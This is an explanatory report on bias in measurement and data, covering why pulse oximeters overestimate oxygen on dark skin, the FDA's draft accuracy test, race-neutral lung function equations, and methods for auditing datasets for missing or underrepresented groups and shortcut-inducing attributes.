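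### How often oximeters miss low oxygen

Researchers had reported the effect of pigment since at least 1987, but it received little attention until 2020. That year a study compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes, using records from 1,333 white and 276 Black patients who were receiving oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital. When the oximeter read between 92% and 96%, which most doctors would find reassuring, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements for Black patients (88 of 749) and 3.6% for white patients (99 of 2,778). In records from intensive care units at 178 other hospitals, the rates were 17.0% and 6.2%, a similar ratio.

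The study used patients' self-reported race rather than measuring skin tone, and it could not identify which devices were at fault. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one maker's oximeters, criticises that study and most of its successors for pooling devices from different makers and drawing conclusions about oximeters in general.

In January 2026, Martin, Doidge and colleagues published *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a much larger study that measured both things. They tested five cheap fingertip models that England's National Health Service (NHS) had given to people with covid-19 to use at home. They recruited 903 patients in 24 intensive care units, deliberately including a higher proportion of people with dark skin than in the population, and collected 11,018 pairs of oximeter readings and blood measurements. A handheld device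 measured each patient's individual typology angle (ITA), a colour measure on which lower values mean darker skin.

At the same true saturation, all five models read higher on dark skin (an ITA of −44°) than on light skin (46°), by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points on average. This difference matters because the NHS had told people at home to seek help if their reading fell to 94% or below. When true saturation was 92% or less, the oximeters still showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements on light skin, depending on the model, and in 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin. False alarms were less common on dark skin. The patients were critically ill, and poor circulation in their fingers may have made the errors larger than they would be for people at home.

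*Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) helps to explain how a small average error can have such a large effect. It uses pooled figures from earlier studies, in which oximeters read too high by an average of 1.16 percentage points for Black patients and 0.44 for white patients. The errors also varied more for Black patients, with a standard deviation of 4.48 points compared with 3.80. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 14% of Black patients and 7% of white patients with a reading of 94% have a true saturation below 88%. The higher average error alone would raise the figure from 7% to only about 10%, and the wider variation accounts for the rest. Correcting the difference in averages would therefore leave some of the gap.

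The standard measure of an oximeter's accuracy conceals much of this. It is the root-mean-square error, which combines the average error with the scatter:

*A* = √(average error² + standard deviation²)

A device whose errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 points scores 2.5 if its average error is zero, and 2.9 if it reads an average of 1.5 points too high on everybody, which is still under the usual limit of 3. Martin and colleagues found no consistent pattern in this measure across skin tones. One reason is that all five models read too low when saturation was high, so the upward bias from pigment made those readings more accurate. Makers still advertise the measure. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports a figure of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones", but a single overall figure cannot show whether errors differ between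 skin tones.

In November 2026 researchers reported the problem in the diagnosis of sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Sleep laboratories commonly count a disturbance only if the oximeter shows a drop of at least 4% in oxygen. Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, examined two large groups of participants in older health studies. According to *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), the share of airflow disturbances that met this criterion was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one group and 20% lower in the other. When the researchers scored severity by heart-rate response instead, they found no comparable difference. The heart-rate score was also associated with heart disease or death among Black participants in both groups, while the oxygen-based scores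 were not. This suggests that the oximeter was missing real events, although the study again compared participants by race and did not measure skin tone.

It is less certain whether missed low oxygen leads to worse care for Black patients. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of hospital studies, concludes that missed low oxygen is probably more common among Black patients than white patients, and that patients who have it do worse. But few studies have tracked each step from a wrong reading to patient harm, and the reviewers judged the evidence on racial differences in harm insufficient.

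### The FDA's draft test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears oximeters for medical use. Its 2013 guidance recommends including at least two people with dark skin in the accuracy study, or 15% of the participants if that is more. The international standard for oximeters requires only ten participants. Pologe and colleagues write that two of the ten must have dark skin, whereas Martin and colleagues write that the standard has no skin tone requirement. Either way, a maker could pass without learning much about how its device performs on dark skin.

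The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft published that January, would raise the number of participants to at least 150 healthy adults, with 20 to 24 pairs of measurements from each. At least a quarter of the participants would have to fall in each of three bands of the ten-shade Monk scale: 1 to 4, 5 to 7, and 8 to 10. The draft sets a minimum for each band rather than matching the makeup of the population. At least half of the participants in the darkest band would need a forehead ITA of −50° or lower, so that a manufacturer could not fill the band with people at its lighter edge. Each band would also have to be at least 40% male and at least 40% female.

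To pass, a device has to meet three criteria:

- Its root-mean-square error over all participants is below 3%.
- The largest difference in average error between any two bands is below 3.5 percentage points when true saturation is between 70% and 85%, and below 1.5 points when it is higher.
- The same two limits hold for a difference of 100° in ITA, measured where the sensor touches the skin.

The maker must show statistically that the true values are below these limits, so a result of 1.4 with a wide margin of error would fail. The 150 volunteers must also be different people from those whose measurements the maker used to fit the calibration curve, so the draft treats them as a test set. Its quotas by skin tone apply to this test set, and a maker could meet them without changing the group it used to fit the curve.

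Martin and colleagues think the limit of 1.5 points may be too loose. In their study, differences of 0.6 to 1.5 points over roughly that range of skin tone accompanied large differences in missed cases of low oxygen. The worst of their five models would probably fail the draft test, but others might well pass it. A criterion based on missed cases would address the danger more directly, but would need many more measurements near the thresholds that doctors use.

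The draft is not binding, and even the final version will contain only recommendations. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October 2026 the FDA put the final version among its second-tier priorities for the coming fiscal year, which it will publish if resources permit. The 2013 guidance applies until the final version is published.

### Too few volunteers, or the wrong light?

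Benner and colleagues estimate that about 85% of people in a typical calibration sample are light-skinned. If light and dark skin need different calibration curves, a more varied sample will not fix the errors, because no single curve can suit both.

There is a good physical reason to think that pulse oximeters read too high on darker skin. They use light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which emit a band of wavelengths, typically more than 20 nanometres wide. Melanin, the main pigment in skin, absorbs the shorter wavelengths in this band more strongly than the longer ones, so the more melanin there is, the more the red light reaching the blood shifts towards longer wavelengths. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less at those wavelengths, so the pulse in the red signal is weaker than it should be, the ratio *R* falls, and the reading rises. Dividing by the average light does not correct for this,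 because melanin changes the light's colour as well as its brightness. The effect grows as oxygen falls, because the blood then contains more haemoglobin without oxygen.

Pologe and colleagues tested this idea by pumping human blood through artificial fingers and shining the oximeter's light through a glass slide. The slide was either clear or coated with a nail polish that absorbs red light in a similar way to melanin. The polish shifted the centre of a red LED's light by about 7 nanometres. They compared readings with and without the polish at eight oxygen levels. A commercial LED oximeter read higher through the polish, especially when oxygen was low. A prototype that used lasers, whose red light spans less than one nanometre, gave the same readings through both slides. The LED oximeter used the same calibration curve in both conditions, so the change cannot be due to the people its maker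 calibrated it on.

Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, made a similar comparison in living animals. Hampshire pigs have dark and pale patches of skin, so a sensor on each can measure the same blood at the same time. The researchers lowered the pigs' oxygen from 100% to about 70% and took around ten arterial samples in each run. On dark skin, *R* changed less as oxygen fell. The difference came from the red signal, while the infrared signal was largely unaffected. The experiment used only two pigs and produced six usable comparisons. Its sensors measured reflected light, whereas most fingertip clips measure light that has passed through the finger.

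A flatter response could also explain the sleep apnoea finding. If an oximeter showed only four-fifths of each change, a true drop of 4.5 points would appear as 3.6 and the laboratory would not count the event. A constant error, such as reading two points too high at every level, would not have this effect because it disappears when the laboratory subtracts one reading from another.

The direction of the effect is consistent across computer simulations. Al-Halawani, Qassem and Kyriacou (2025), in *Monte Carlo Simulation of the Effect of Melanin Concentration on Light–Tissue Interactions*, simulated particles of light passing through a model finger and obtained separate calibration curves for light, moderate and dark skin. Chan, Rathod and Franklin (2025), in *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models*, varied the amount of melanin in 43 steps and saturation in 11. When they fitted a curve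 to the lightest skin and applied it to the rest, the largest error was 46.67%. Real devices have far smaller errors, so the simulations are of little use for estimating the size of the problem.

We can use the textbook line again to calculate the effect of a more varied sample. We assume that dark skin lowers *R* by 0.1 at every oxygen level and that light skin has no effect on it. A manufacturer then calibrates the device on a mixture of the two groups, keeping the slope of the line and adjusting only its height.

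| Dark-skinned share of the calibration sample | Average error on light skin | Average error on dark skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| 15% | −0.4 | +2.1 | 2.5 |
| 50% | −1.25 | +1.25 | 2.5 |
| 100% | −2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The make-up of the calibration sample determines which group gets accurate readings, but the gap between the groups stays the same. Benner and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the physics, and add that a device calibrated mostly on dark skin would give more false alarms on light skin. The device in this example would fail the FDA's 1.5-point limit in every row, because the limit applies to the gap. To pass, a maker would have to change the device rather than recruit different volunteers for calibration.

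The two explanations are therefore compatible. Melanin and the LED's spectrum account for most of the gap, and the light-skinned samples explain why dark-skinned people get readings that are too high, when light-skinned people might instead have got readings that are too low. The role of the spectrum is not fully settled. Putcha and colleagues stress that dark skin weakens and scatters red light, which would leave a noisier signal even with a perfectly narrow source. The nail polish experiment favours the spectrum as the explanation, since the polish also dimmed the laser's light without changing the readings, but the experiment used an artificial finger, which has none of the variation in a real one.

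### Correcting the reading or changing the light

If each skin tone needs its own curve, a maker could supply several, or one formula with skin tone as an extra term. Chan and colleagues tried the second option in their simulation. They started from a quadratic curve and let the coefficient of *R* depend on the fraction of melanin, *m*:

SpO₂ = *aR*² + (*b* + *c*₁*m*²)*R* + *c*

This cut the largest error from 46.67% to 3.21%. They fitted and assessed the formula on the same simulated data, so it would probably work less well on people. It also works only if the estimate of melanin is accurate to within 5%. That is demanding, given that the two instruments Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues compared gave widely different readings on the same foreheads. The forehead may also be the wrong place to measure. Pologe and colleagues point out that a dark-skinned person's finger is often much darker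 just behind the nail than under it, so the amount of melanin in the light's path depends on the finger's size and how far it goes into the clip.

Chan and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to adjust real readings by ITA improved them for people with dark skin but made them worse for others. Al-Halawani and colleagues multiplied their simulated curves by correction factors (1.21 for moderate skin and 2.17 for dark), but the curves for reflected light still did not match over the whole range. The same method had worked better in their earlier simulations of light passing through a finger. Correction may therefore be harder in a smartwatch, which relies on reflected light, than in a fingertip clip.

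In practice, a nurse who had to choose a skin tone setting before each reading would sometimes choose wrongly or leave the device on the last patient's setting. Philips engineers offered a similar choice on their television camera, but a mistake there only made the picture worse.

The other approach is to use light with such a narrow range of wavelengths that melanin cannot shift its colour. Pologe and colleagues tested their laser prototype on 18 volunteers, nine from the three lightest Monk shades and nine from the three darkest. Each person wore four laser sensors and two commercial LED oximeters at once while the researchers lowered their oxygen levels.

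| Device | Average error, light skin | Average error, dark skin | Gap | Root-mean-square error, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED oximeter (Rad-97) | 2.27 | 3.07 | 0.80 | 3.77 |
| LED oximeter (PM1000N) | 1.03 | 3.25 | 2.22 | 3.24 |
| Laser prototype | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.90 |

The results are promising, but the paper's title goes too far in saying that lasers eliminate the effect. Nine people per group is too few to rule out a modest gap, and all of them came from the ends of the scale. The team also excluded data points where the laser device's pulse signal was too weak. Four of the five authors worked for the company that owns the prototype, which the FDA had not approved for clinical use.

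Benner and colleagues estimate how well a device with single-wavelength light could perform. They expect it to match how existing oximeters would perform on skin without melanin. To estimate this, they plotted the average errors for white and Black patients against typical amounts of melanin and extended a straight line through the two points to zero melanin. By this estimate, hidden low oxygen would fall from 5.4% to 0.9% for Black patients and from 2.6% to 0.9% for white patients, who would benefit because they have melanin too. But two points cannot show whether the relationship is linear, and the melanin figures and oximeter errors came from different people. The estimate also assumes that a laser device would match skin without melanin in every respect, including scatter. Its makers would also have to keep the beam from heating the skin, and filters that narrow an LED's light are expensive.

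Some makers are instead adjusting how their devices process the signal. Medtronic says its FDA-cleared Nell-EQ processor supports more consistent readings across skin tones. Buyers should ask for the average error by skin tone and the share of missed cases at the thresholds they use.

A better light source is the most attractive remedy if larger independent trials confirm that it works, because nobody would have to measure or guess a patient's skin tone. Any design would still need better sampling, because only a varied test set can show whether the gap has closed. While LED devices remain in use, a more balanced calibration sample would help somewhat by moving the curve down, so that the devices missed fewer cases of low oxygen on dark skin but gave more false alarms on light skin. Missing low oxygen is usually more dangerous than a false alarm, so many hospitals might accept that trade-off.

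### Lung function: from separate equations to one

A spirometer measures, in litres, how much air a person can blow out after a full breath and how much of it comes out in the first second. It works equally well for people of every skin tone and race. These matter only afterwards, when a laboratory compares the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. That value comes from a reference equation, which statisticians fit to measurements of healthy people who have never smoked.

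For decades these equations also took account of race. On average, healthy Black people in the reference samples blew out less air than white people of the same age, sex and height, and laboratories commonly set expected values for Black patients 10 to 15% lower. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international group of researchers, published equations based on about 74,000 people, about three-quarters of them white. The equations had separate versions for white people, African Americans, north-east Asians and south-east Asians, plus an average for everybody else. The Black participants were African Americans, so the equations were of little use to a clinic in Nigeria or Kenya.

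Bowerman and colleagues refitted the same data to produce a single equation, GLI Global, in *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements* (2023). They gave more weight to people from the smaller groups so that the white majority would not dominate the result. The American Thoracic Society, a professional body for lung specialists, recommended race-neutral equations the same year.

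Suppose, using invented figures, that the old equations predict 4.0 litres for a white man and 3.4 for a Black man of the same age and height, that the new equation predicts 3.7 for both, and that a doctor suspects disease below 80% of the predicted value. Switching to the new equation would move a Black man who blows out 2.9 litres from 85% to 78%, making his result abnormal, and a white man who blows out 3.1 litres from 78% to 84%, making his normal.

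*Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao and colleagues, 2024) used data on about 369,000 people to estimate the effects of the switch across the United States. Among the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who could complete the test, the switch would change whether 12.5 million counted as having impaired breathing. One type of impairment, in which lung volume seems low but the airways are not blocked, would become 141% more common among Black people and 69% less common among white people. The switch would also change 2.28 million people's eligibility for certain jobs and the severity grade of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease for 2.05 million. Annual disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for white veterans.

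Supporters of separate equations start from the fact that the differences appear among healthy people. Under one equation, a healthy Black person is more likely than a healthy white person to get an abnormal result. Because of that result, a patient can have unnecessary tests, a firefighter can lose a job, or a surgeon can decide not to remove a tumour. White patients face the opposite risk, that a doctor will overlook early disease. A common explanation for the difference is that Black people have, on average, longer legs and shorter trunks for their height. Bowerman and colleagues tested this in a US survey. Adding sitting height to the equations improved them slightly but did not account for the differences between groups.

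Critics of separate equations reply that "healthy" in these samples means only that a person does not smoke and has no known lung disease. Polluted air, premature birth, childhood infections and poor nutrition can all reduce lung capacity, and in the United States they affect Black people more often. An equation based on the resulting average for Black people counts this damage as normal. Using it may delay a diagnosis or lead to compensation being denied to someone whose lungs are damaged. Race is also a crude category. It groups together people with very different ancestry, does not clearly classify someone with one Black and one white parent, and may depend on what a technician writes on a form.

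Diao and colleagues also compared how well the two sets of equations predicted symptoms, new disease and death, and found them about equally accurate. This counts against separate equations, because adjusting for race should improve predictions. It doesn't settle where to draw the line between normal and abnormal, though, because this kind of accuracy measures whether an equation ranks sicker people below healthier ones. Two equations can rank people almost identically and still place millions of them on different sides of a cut-off.

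A drawback of GLI Global is that its range of normal values is wider, because it covers several populations at once. A result therefore has to be further from the average to count as abnormal. Bowerman and colleagues advise doctors to consider symptoms and medical history as well, particularly when a job or an insurance claim depends on the result. If a patient has earlier results, comparing the new ones with those almost entirely avoids the need to choose an equation.

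### When several curves are justified

An oximeter's readings can be checked against a blood sample, so engineers can show whether two groups need different calibration curves and whether a correction makes each group's readings more accurate. A lung function equation can't be checked this way because it defines what counts as normal. A blood test or a better spirometer cannot show whether a Black man's expected value should be 3.4 or 3.7 litres. That depends partly on how much of the difference between groups comes from preventable harm, which nobody has measured well, and partly on which mistakes are worse for the patient.

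The variable that separates the curves also matters. Melanin alters an oximeter's signal, so it makes sense to base the curve on melanin at the fingertip if the device can measure it. Race is a poor substitute because people who describe themselves as Black vary widely in skin tone. In lung function equations, race stands in for a mixture of body shape and living conditions that the equations leave out. Anyone considering a separate curve for a group should first look for the cause of the difference and try to measure it, or redesign the instrument so that the cause no longer affects it. If neither is possible, a single curve is safer when people would often be assigned to the wrong group or when the group's average may itself reflect harm. Users then need to know the curve's average error for each group or, where no true value exists, how often it labels healthy members of each group abnormal.

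## Auditing a dataset for missing groups

Researchers could show that oximeters read too high on dark skin only because somebody had recorded the race or skin tone of the people tested. Many datasets have no such records, or have them but nobody has added up the totals. An audit of composition establishes who is in a dataset and who is missing. The builders can carry one out before release, and a hospital or company can do the same before it uses data that someone else collected. The work has five parts:

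1. Read the documentation, or write it if there is none.
2. Compare each group's share of the data with its share of the target population.
3. Search for combinations of attributes that have too few cases.
4. If the data have no group labels, find a substitute and estimate its error. This has to happen before any counting.
5. Check whether the outcome that the system must predict is linked to a group, a clinic or a recording device.

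### What the documentation should contain

A manufacturer of electronic components supplies a datasheet with each one, listing its characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for data. Their datasheet is a long list of questions, worded to discourage yes-or-no answers. These matter most to someone looking for missing groups:

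- What larger set did the cases come from, and how did the builders choose them?
- Is the sample representative of that larger set, and how did the builders check? If it isn't, why not?
- Which subpopulations does the dataset identify, by what method, and how large is each?
- Did people report their own attributes, or did somebody infer them?
- What information is missing from individual records, and why?

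Gebru and colleagues advise dataset builders to read the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They also oppose automating the answers, because answering the questions is partly meant to make builders think about their choices.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents STANDING Together, a more detailed standard for health data. Its 29 recommendations came out of several rounds of voting by specialists and members of the public from 25 countries, and 18 of them concern documentation. Under these, builders should name any groups they know to be missing and explain why. They should state what proportion of people they recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", and whether some groups have more gaps in their records than others. They should also explain any merging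 of categories, since folding a small group into "other" can hide it even though its members are in the data. If publishing people's attributes could endanger them, builders should publish only totals.

The standard also calls for identifying the devices that produced the measurements. Alderman and colleagues give the example of the pulse oximeter, which is less accurate for patients with dark skin. A hospital dataset could include plenty of these patients and still be misleading about them, because their recorded oxygen levels are too high.

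Auditors should expect gaps in a dataset's documentation. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that the documentation of public datasets describes their uses and purpose fairly fully, but is least complete on how the data were collected and processed. Auditors need that information to work out why a group is missing. *Analyzing Representation and Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (Vinasiththamby, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, found that documentation sometimes called a dataset diverse even though the dataset markedly underrepresented certain groups. Of the three face datasets it examined, MORPH-II and VGGFace2 were substantially unbalanced, while Balanced Faces in the Wild was designed to be balanced. Gebru and colleagues themselves warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, so auditors still have to count how many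 examples it has from each group.

### Comparing the data with the population

The basic measure is the representation ratio, a group's share of the dataset divided by its share of the target population. If a group makes up 3% of the data and 12% of the population, its ratio is 0.25. In a dataset of 10,000, it has 300 cases, a quarter of the 1,200 that a proportional sample would include. Raising the ratio to 1 would take about 1,023 more cases from the group, rather than 900, because the new cases also make the dataset bigger.

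The population figures should describe the people the system will be used on, which often rules out the national census. A census suits a product for the general public. For a program that will read scans at one hospital, the hospital's own admission records are better, because patients are older and sicker than local residents. A cancer registry would suit a program that grades tumours. The categories in the population figures must also match those in the dataset. If people chose their own race on the census but annotators assigned it in the dataset, part of any difference may come from the labelling. Censuses rarely record skin tone, so an auditor may have to rely on a survey that measured it, or skip the ratio and check only whether each band of shades has a minimum number of cases.

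Missing answers can affect the calculation more than anything else. Suppose 3% of the records name the group and another 10% say "unknown". The group's true share could be anywhere from 3% to 13%, and its ratio from 0.25 to 1.08, so the records aren't enough to tell whether the group is badly underrepresented or slightly overrepresented.

In a small dataset, a group can also be underrepresented by chance. A random sample of 50 people would include two or fewer members of a group that makes up 12% of the population about one time in twenty, so a low ratio in a sample that small is weak evidence of a fault in the collection. In a random sample of 10,000, chance could not plausibly explain a 3% share for the same group.

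The auditor should count people as well as images. Three hundred photographs of 300 people contain much more variety than 300 photographs of 15 people, but the two sets look the same if the auditor counts only files. For this reason, Alderman and colleagues want documentation to state how many individuals a dataset represents and how to tell one person's records from another's.

An auditor also needs a minimum count, because the ratio doesn't measure how many cases a group has. The 12% group would have only 12 cases in a dataset of 100 even at a ratio of 1, but 30,000 in a dataset of a million at a ratio of 0.25.

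### Searching for thin combinations

In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 face images, half the people are women, 15% are over 60 and 10% have dark skin. An auditor counts the dark-skinned women over 60 and finds 12. Someone who saw only the three percentages and assumed the attributes were independent would expect 75 (10,000 × 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.10). The table gives invented but consistent figures for the rest of the dataset.

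| Group | Expected if independent | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| Women | – | 5,000 |
| People over 60 | – | 1,500 |
| Dark-skinned people | – | 1,000 |
| Women over 60 | 750 | 700 |
| Dark-skinned women | 500 | 430 |
| Dark-skinned people over 60 | 150 | 90 |
| Dark-skinned women over 60 | 75 | 12 |

The 75 is only a rough expectation, because the attributes may not be independent in the population either. If dark-skinned people in the target population are younger on average, a proportional sample would contain fewer than 75 older dark-skinned women. The auditor should compare the 12 with the population figure for that combination, if one exists.

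A spreadsheet is enough to check combinations of three attributes. When there are ten or more, there are too many combinations to inspect by eye, but *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) shows how a computer can search them. The paper defines a pattern as a set of conditions that fixes some attributes and leaves the others open. For example, "dark-skinned women of any age" fixes skin tone and gender but leaves age open. A pattern is uncovered if fewer cases match it than some threshold, and the paper suggests about 30 as a rule of thumb.

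Listing every uncovered pattern would produce a great deal of repetition. If a dataset had only five people over 60, then older women, older men, older dark-skinned people and so on would all be uncovered as well. Asudeh and colleagues therefore look for maximal uncovered patterns, which are the broadest descriptions of each gap. Write cov(*P*) for the number of cases that match a pattern *P*, and τ for the threshold. *P* is a maximal uncovered pattern if

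cov(*P*) < τ, and cov(*P′*) ≥ τ for every *P′* made by dropping one condition from *P*.

In the example, with a threshold of 30, "dark-skinned women over 60" is such a pattern. It has 12 cases, and dropping one of its three conditions raises the count to 90, 430 or 700, depending on the condition. If the auditor raises the threshold to 100, the pattern becomes "dark-skinned people over 60", because that broader group has only 90 cases. The threshold therefore affects which data the builders collect. Thirty cases are enough to stop a group from being overlooked, but far too few to measure how well a system works for it. With a true error rate of 10%, the margin of error on 30 cases would be about 11 percentage points either way.

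All the search methods use one fact: adding a condition can never increase the number of matching cases. Asudeh and colleagues offer three algorithms:

- Pattern-Breaker starts with everybody and adds conditions one at a time. When a count falls below the threshold it goes no further down that branch, since every narrower pattern must be uncovered too. It works best when the gaps are broad.
- Pattern-Combiner starts with the fully specified combinations and merges them into broader ones by adding their counts. It works best when there are few gaps and they are narrow.
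- DeepDiver adds conditions until it reaches an uncovered pattern, then removes conditions until it finds the broadest version of that gap. It can then skip every pattern that is broader or narrower than the one it found.

No algorithm can find all maximal uncovered patterns quickly in every case, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of attributes. A sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes and a threshold of 50 had several thousand, but only one involved a single attribute and fewer than 40 involved two. A dataset builder with a limited budget would start with those.

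Asudeh and colleagues also searched records of 6,889 people that the news organisation ProPublica had published while investigating COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They used sex, four age bands, four racial categories and seven kinds of marital status. With a threshold of only 10, every attribute value had enough people, so checking one attribute at a time would have revealed no gaps. They found 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which had just two conditions. One was widowed Hispanic people. The records included only two, both of whom had offended several times.

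Someone who knows the subject has to review the list of missing combinations before anyone collects more data, because some are impossible or too rare to matter. For the rest, one new case can help fill several gaps. For instance, a widowed Hispanic woman over 60 would count towards both widowed Hispanic people and older Hispanic people. Finding the smallest set of additions generally takes a computer too long, so Asudeh and colleagues use a shortcut that repeatedly picks the combination that fills the most remaining gaps.

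### Data without group labels

Counting people by group requires knowing who belongs to each one. Self-report is usually the best way to find out how people identify, and Alderman and colleagues recommend it wherever possible. Its main weakness is that some people do not answer, and they may differ from those who do. Self-ratings of skin tone also depend partly on racial identity.

If the people in the data can't be contacted, annotators can label them from their pictures. They don't need to label every image. If a group's true share is 3%, a random sample of 1,000 images will estimate it to within about one percentage point. Annotators' errors are a bigger concern than sampling error. Annotators agree on skin tone well enough to count people in broad bands of the Monk scale, but not in single shades.

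Location is an easier substitute. An auditor may know the hospital, postcode or country a record came from, and assume that the person resembles most people there. How well this works depends on the place. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a set of clinical notes from Johns Hopkins Medicine in Baltimore, all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the children's patients were Black. An auditor could infer sex from the first department and, almost always, race from the second, but might be able to infer neither from a surgical department. The method also misclassifies people who belong to a minority where they live, who are the people an audit of missing groups is meant to find.

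Another option is to let a program infer the attribute from a face, a voice or a name. This is fast, but it can badly distort the count of a small group. Let *p* be the group's true share, *s* the fraction of its members whom the program recognises, and *f* the fraction of everybody else whom it wrongly assigns to the group. The share that the auditor measures is then

*m* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

If a group makes up 3% of a dataset, a program that recognises 90% of its members and wrongly includes 5% of other people would put its share at about 7.6%. If the group makes up 12% of the population, its representation ratio would appear to be 0.63 instead of 0.25. Nearly two-thirds of the people the program placed in the group would not belong to it, so looking through their pictures would not help much either.

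An auditor who knows *s* and *f* can calculate the true share, since *p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). But those rates have to come from a carefully hand-labelled sample of the same dataset. Rates from other datasets are unreliable, because a program that labels one dataset well may do much worse on another, as Khan and Fu's did.

Finally, an auditor can look for gaps without naming groups in advance. A trained model turns each image into a list of numbers, called its internal representation, and similar images get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm uses these numbers to sort the images into clusters, and a person looks at what the images in each cluster have in common. This can reveal shortages nobody thought to check for, such as too few faces photographed in poor light. But a cluster may correspond to a background or a camera instead of a group of people, and 12 older dark-skinned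 women among 10,000 images would probably be scattered across several clusters. Clustering can suggest which attributes to label, but it can't reliably count a small group.

### Links between the outcome, the group and the camera

A system can learn the wrong patterns even when its dataset contains enough people from every group. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) gives the example of a skin cancer dataset with half its pictures from a specialist cancer clinic and half from a general one. The two clinics use different cameras, and the cancer clinic often lays a ruler beside a growth to track its size. A program can then score well by detecting rulers and recognising cameras, which researchers call shortcut learning. The program would be unreliable for a patient who photographed a mole with a phone, and patients with no specialist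 clinic nearby would suffer most.

An auditor with the right records can look for simple cases by hand. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* says that the mix of slide scanners in a dataset should not depend on the patients' age, although the mix of diagnoses can reasonably do so. If most of the older patients' slides came from one scanner, an auditor could not tell whether a program's errors on those slides were due to age or to the scanner.

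Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA have developed a more general check, G-AUDIT, which Drenkow and colleagues describe. It gives every recorded attribute two scores. The first, utility, measures how much the attribute reveals about the label, meaning the answer that the system is supposed to learn. It is the mutual information between the two:

utility = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*)

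Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label *Y*, and *H*(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the attribute *A*. If the cancer clinic's pictures are 80% malignant and the general clinic's are 20%, the overall figure is 50%, and the uncertainty is one bit. Knowing the clinic reduces it to 0.72 bits, so the clinic's utility is 0.28. (Drenkow and colleagues also adjust the score for chance.)

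The second score, detectability, measures whether a program could infer the attribute from the data alone. A ruler that is mentioned in the records but never appears in the images cannot mislead a program that uses only the images. To measure detectability, the researchers train a separate program to predict the attribute from each image, then compare its predictions with the true values on images not used in training.

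But the program might guess the clinic by recognising the cancer, in which case there would be no shortcut. So when the disease affects how the image looks, the researchers train one program on malignant images only and another on benign ones only. When the label instead depends on the data, as death depends on a patient's condition, they don't split the cases by label, because splitting can create a link where none exists. For example, among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated among patients in general.

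Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to a public collection of 25,331 images of skin growths, leaving out any with missing attributes. These were the scores:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
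| Skin colour (Fitzpatrick) | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest attributes have nothing to do with the patient. Image size and year probably reflect which camera or clinic produced the image, and a program could still detect them after the researchers had shrunk every image to the same dimensions. The utilities look small, so the team estimated how much a shortcut of that strength could harm performance. They added an artificial mark to the images, varied how often it matched the diagnosis, and trained programs on them. They then tested the programs on images where the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. When the mark's utility was similar to those they had found, the programs' AUC fell by about 0.2. An AUC of 1 means that a program ranks every malignant image above every benign one, and 0.5 means chance. This is a worst-case estimate, because it assumes that a program can always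 see the mark and that the link between mark and disease is completely reversed in use.

The zero for skin colour does not show that the collection represents dark skin adequately. If almost everyone in a dataset has light skin, skin colour can reveal very little about the diagnoses overall, so the utility stays low because a group is nearly absent. Leaving out images with missing attributes may also remove some groups more than others. The tool can therefore supplement a count of the people in each group but can't replace it.

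One task was to recognise language that stigmatises patients in 5,201 passages from the Johns Hopkins notes. Medical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex for two of the three kinds of language studied. Race and sex could still matter, because some departments treat almost entirely one group, and a program that learned to recognise the department would treat that group differently. Another task was to predict death from 34,386 intensive care records. Many of the most detectable attributes in those records were missing measurements, and a missing temperature, for example, might reflect how a ward works more than how ill the patient is.

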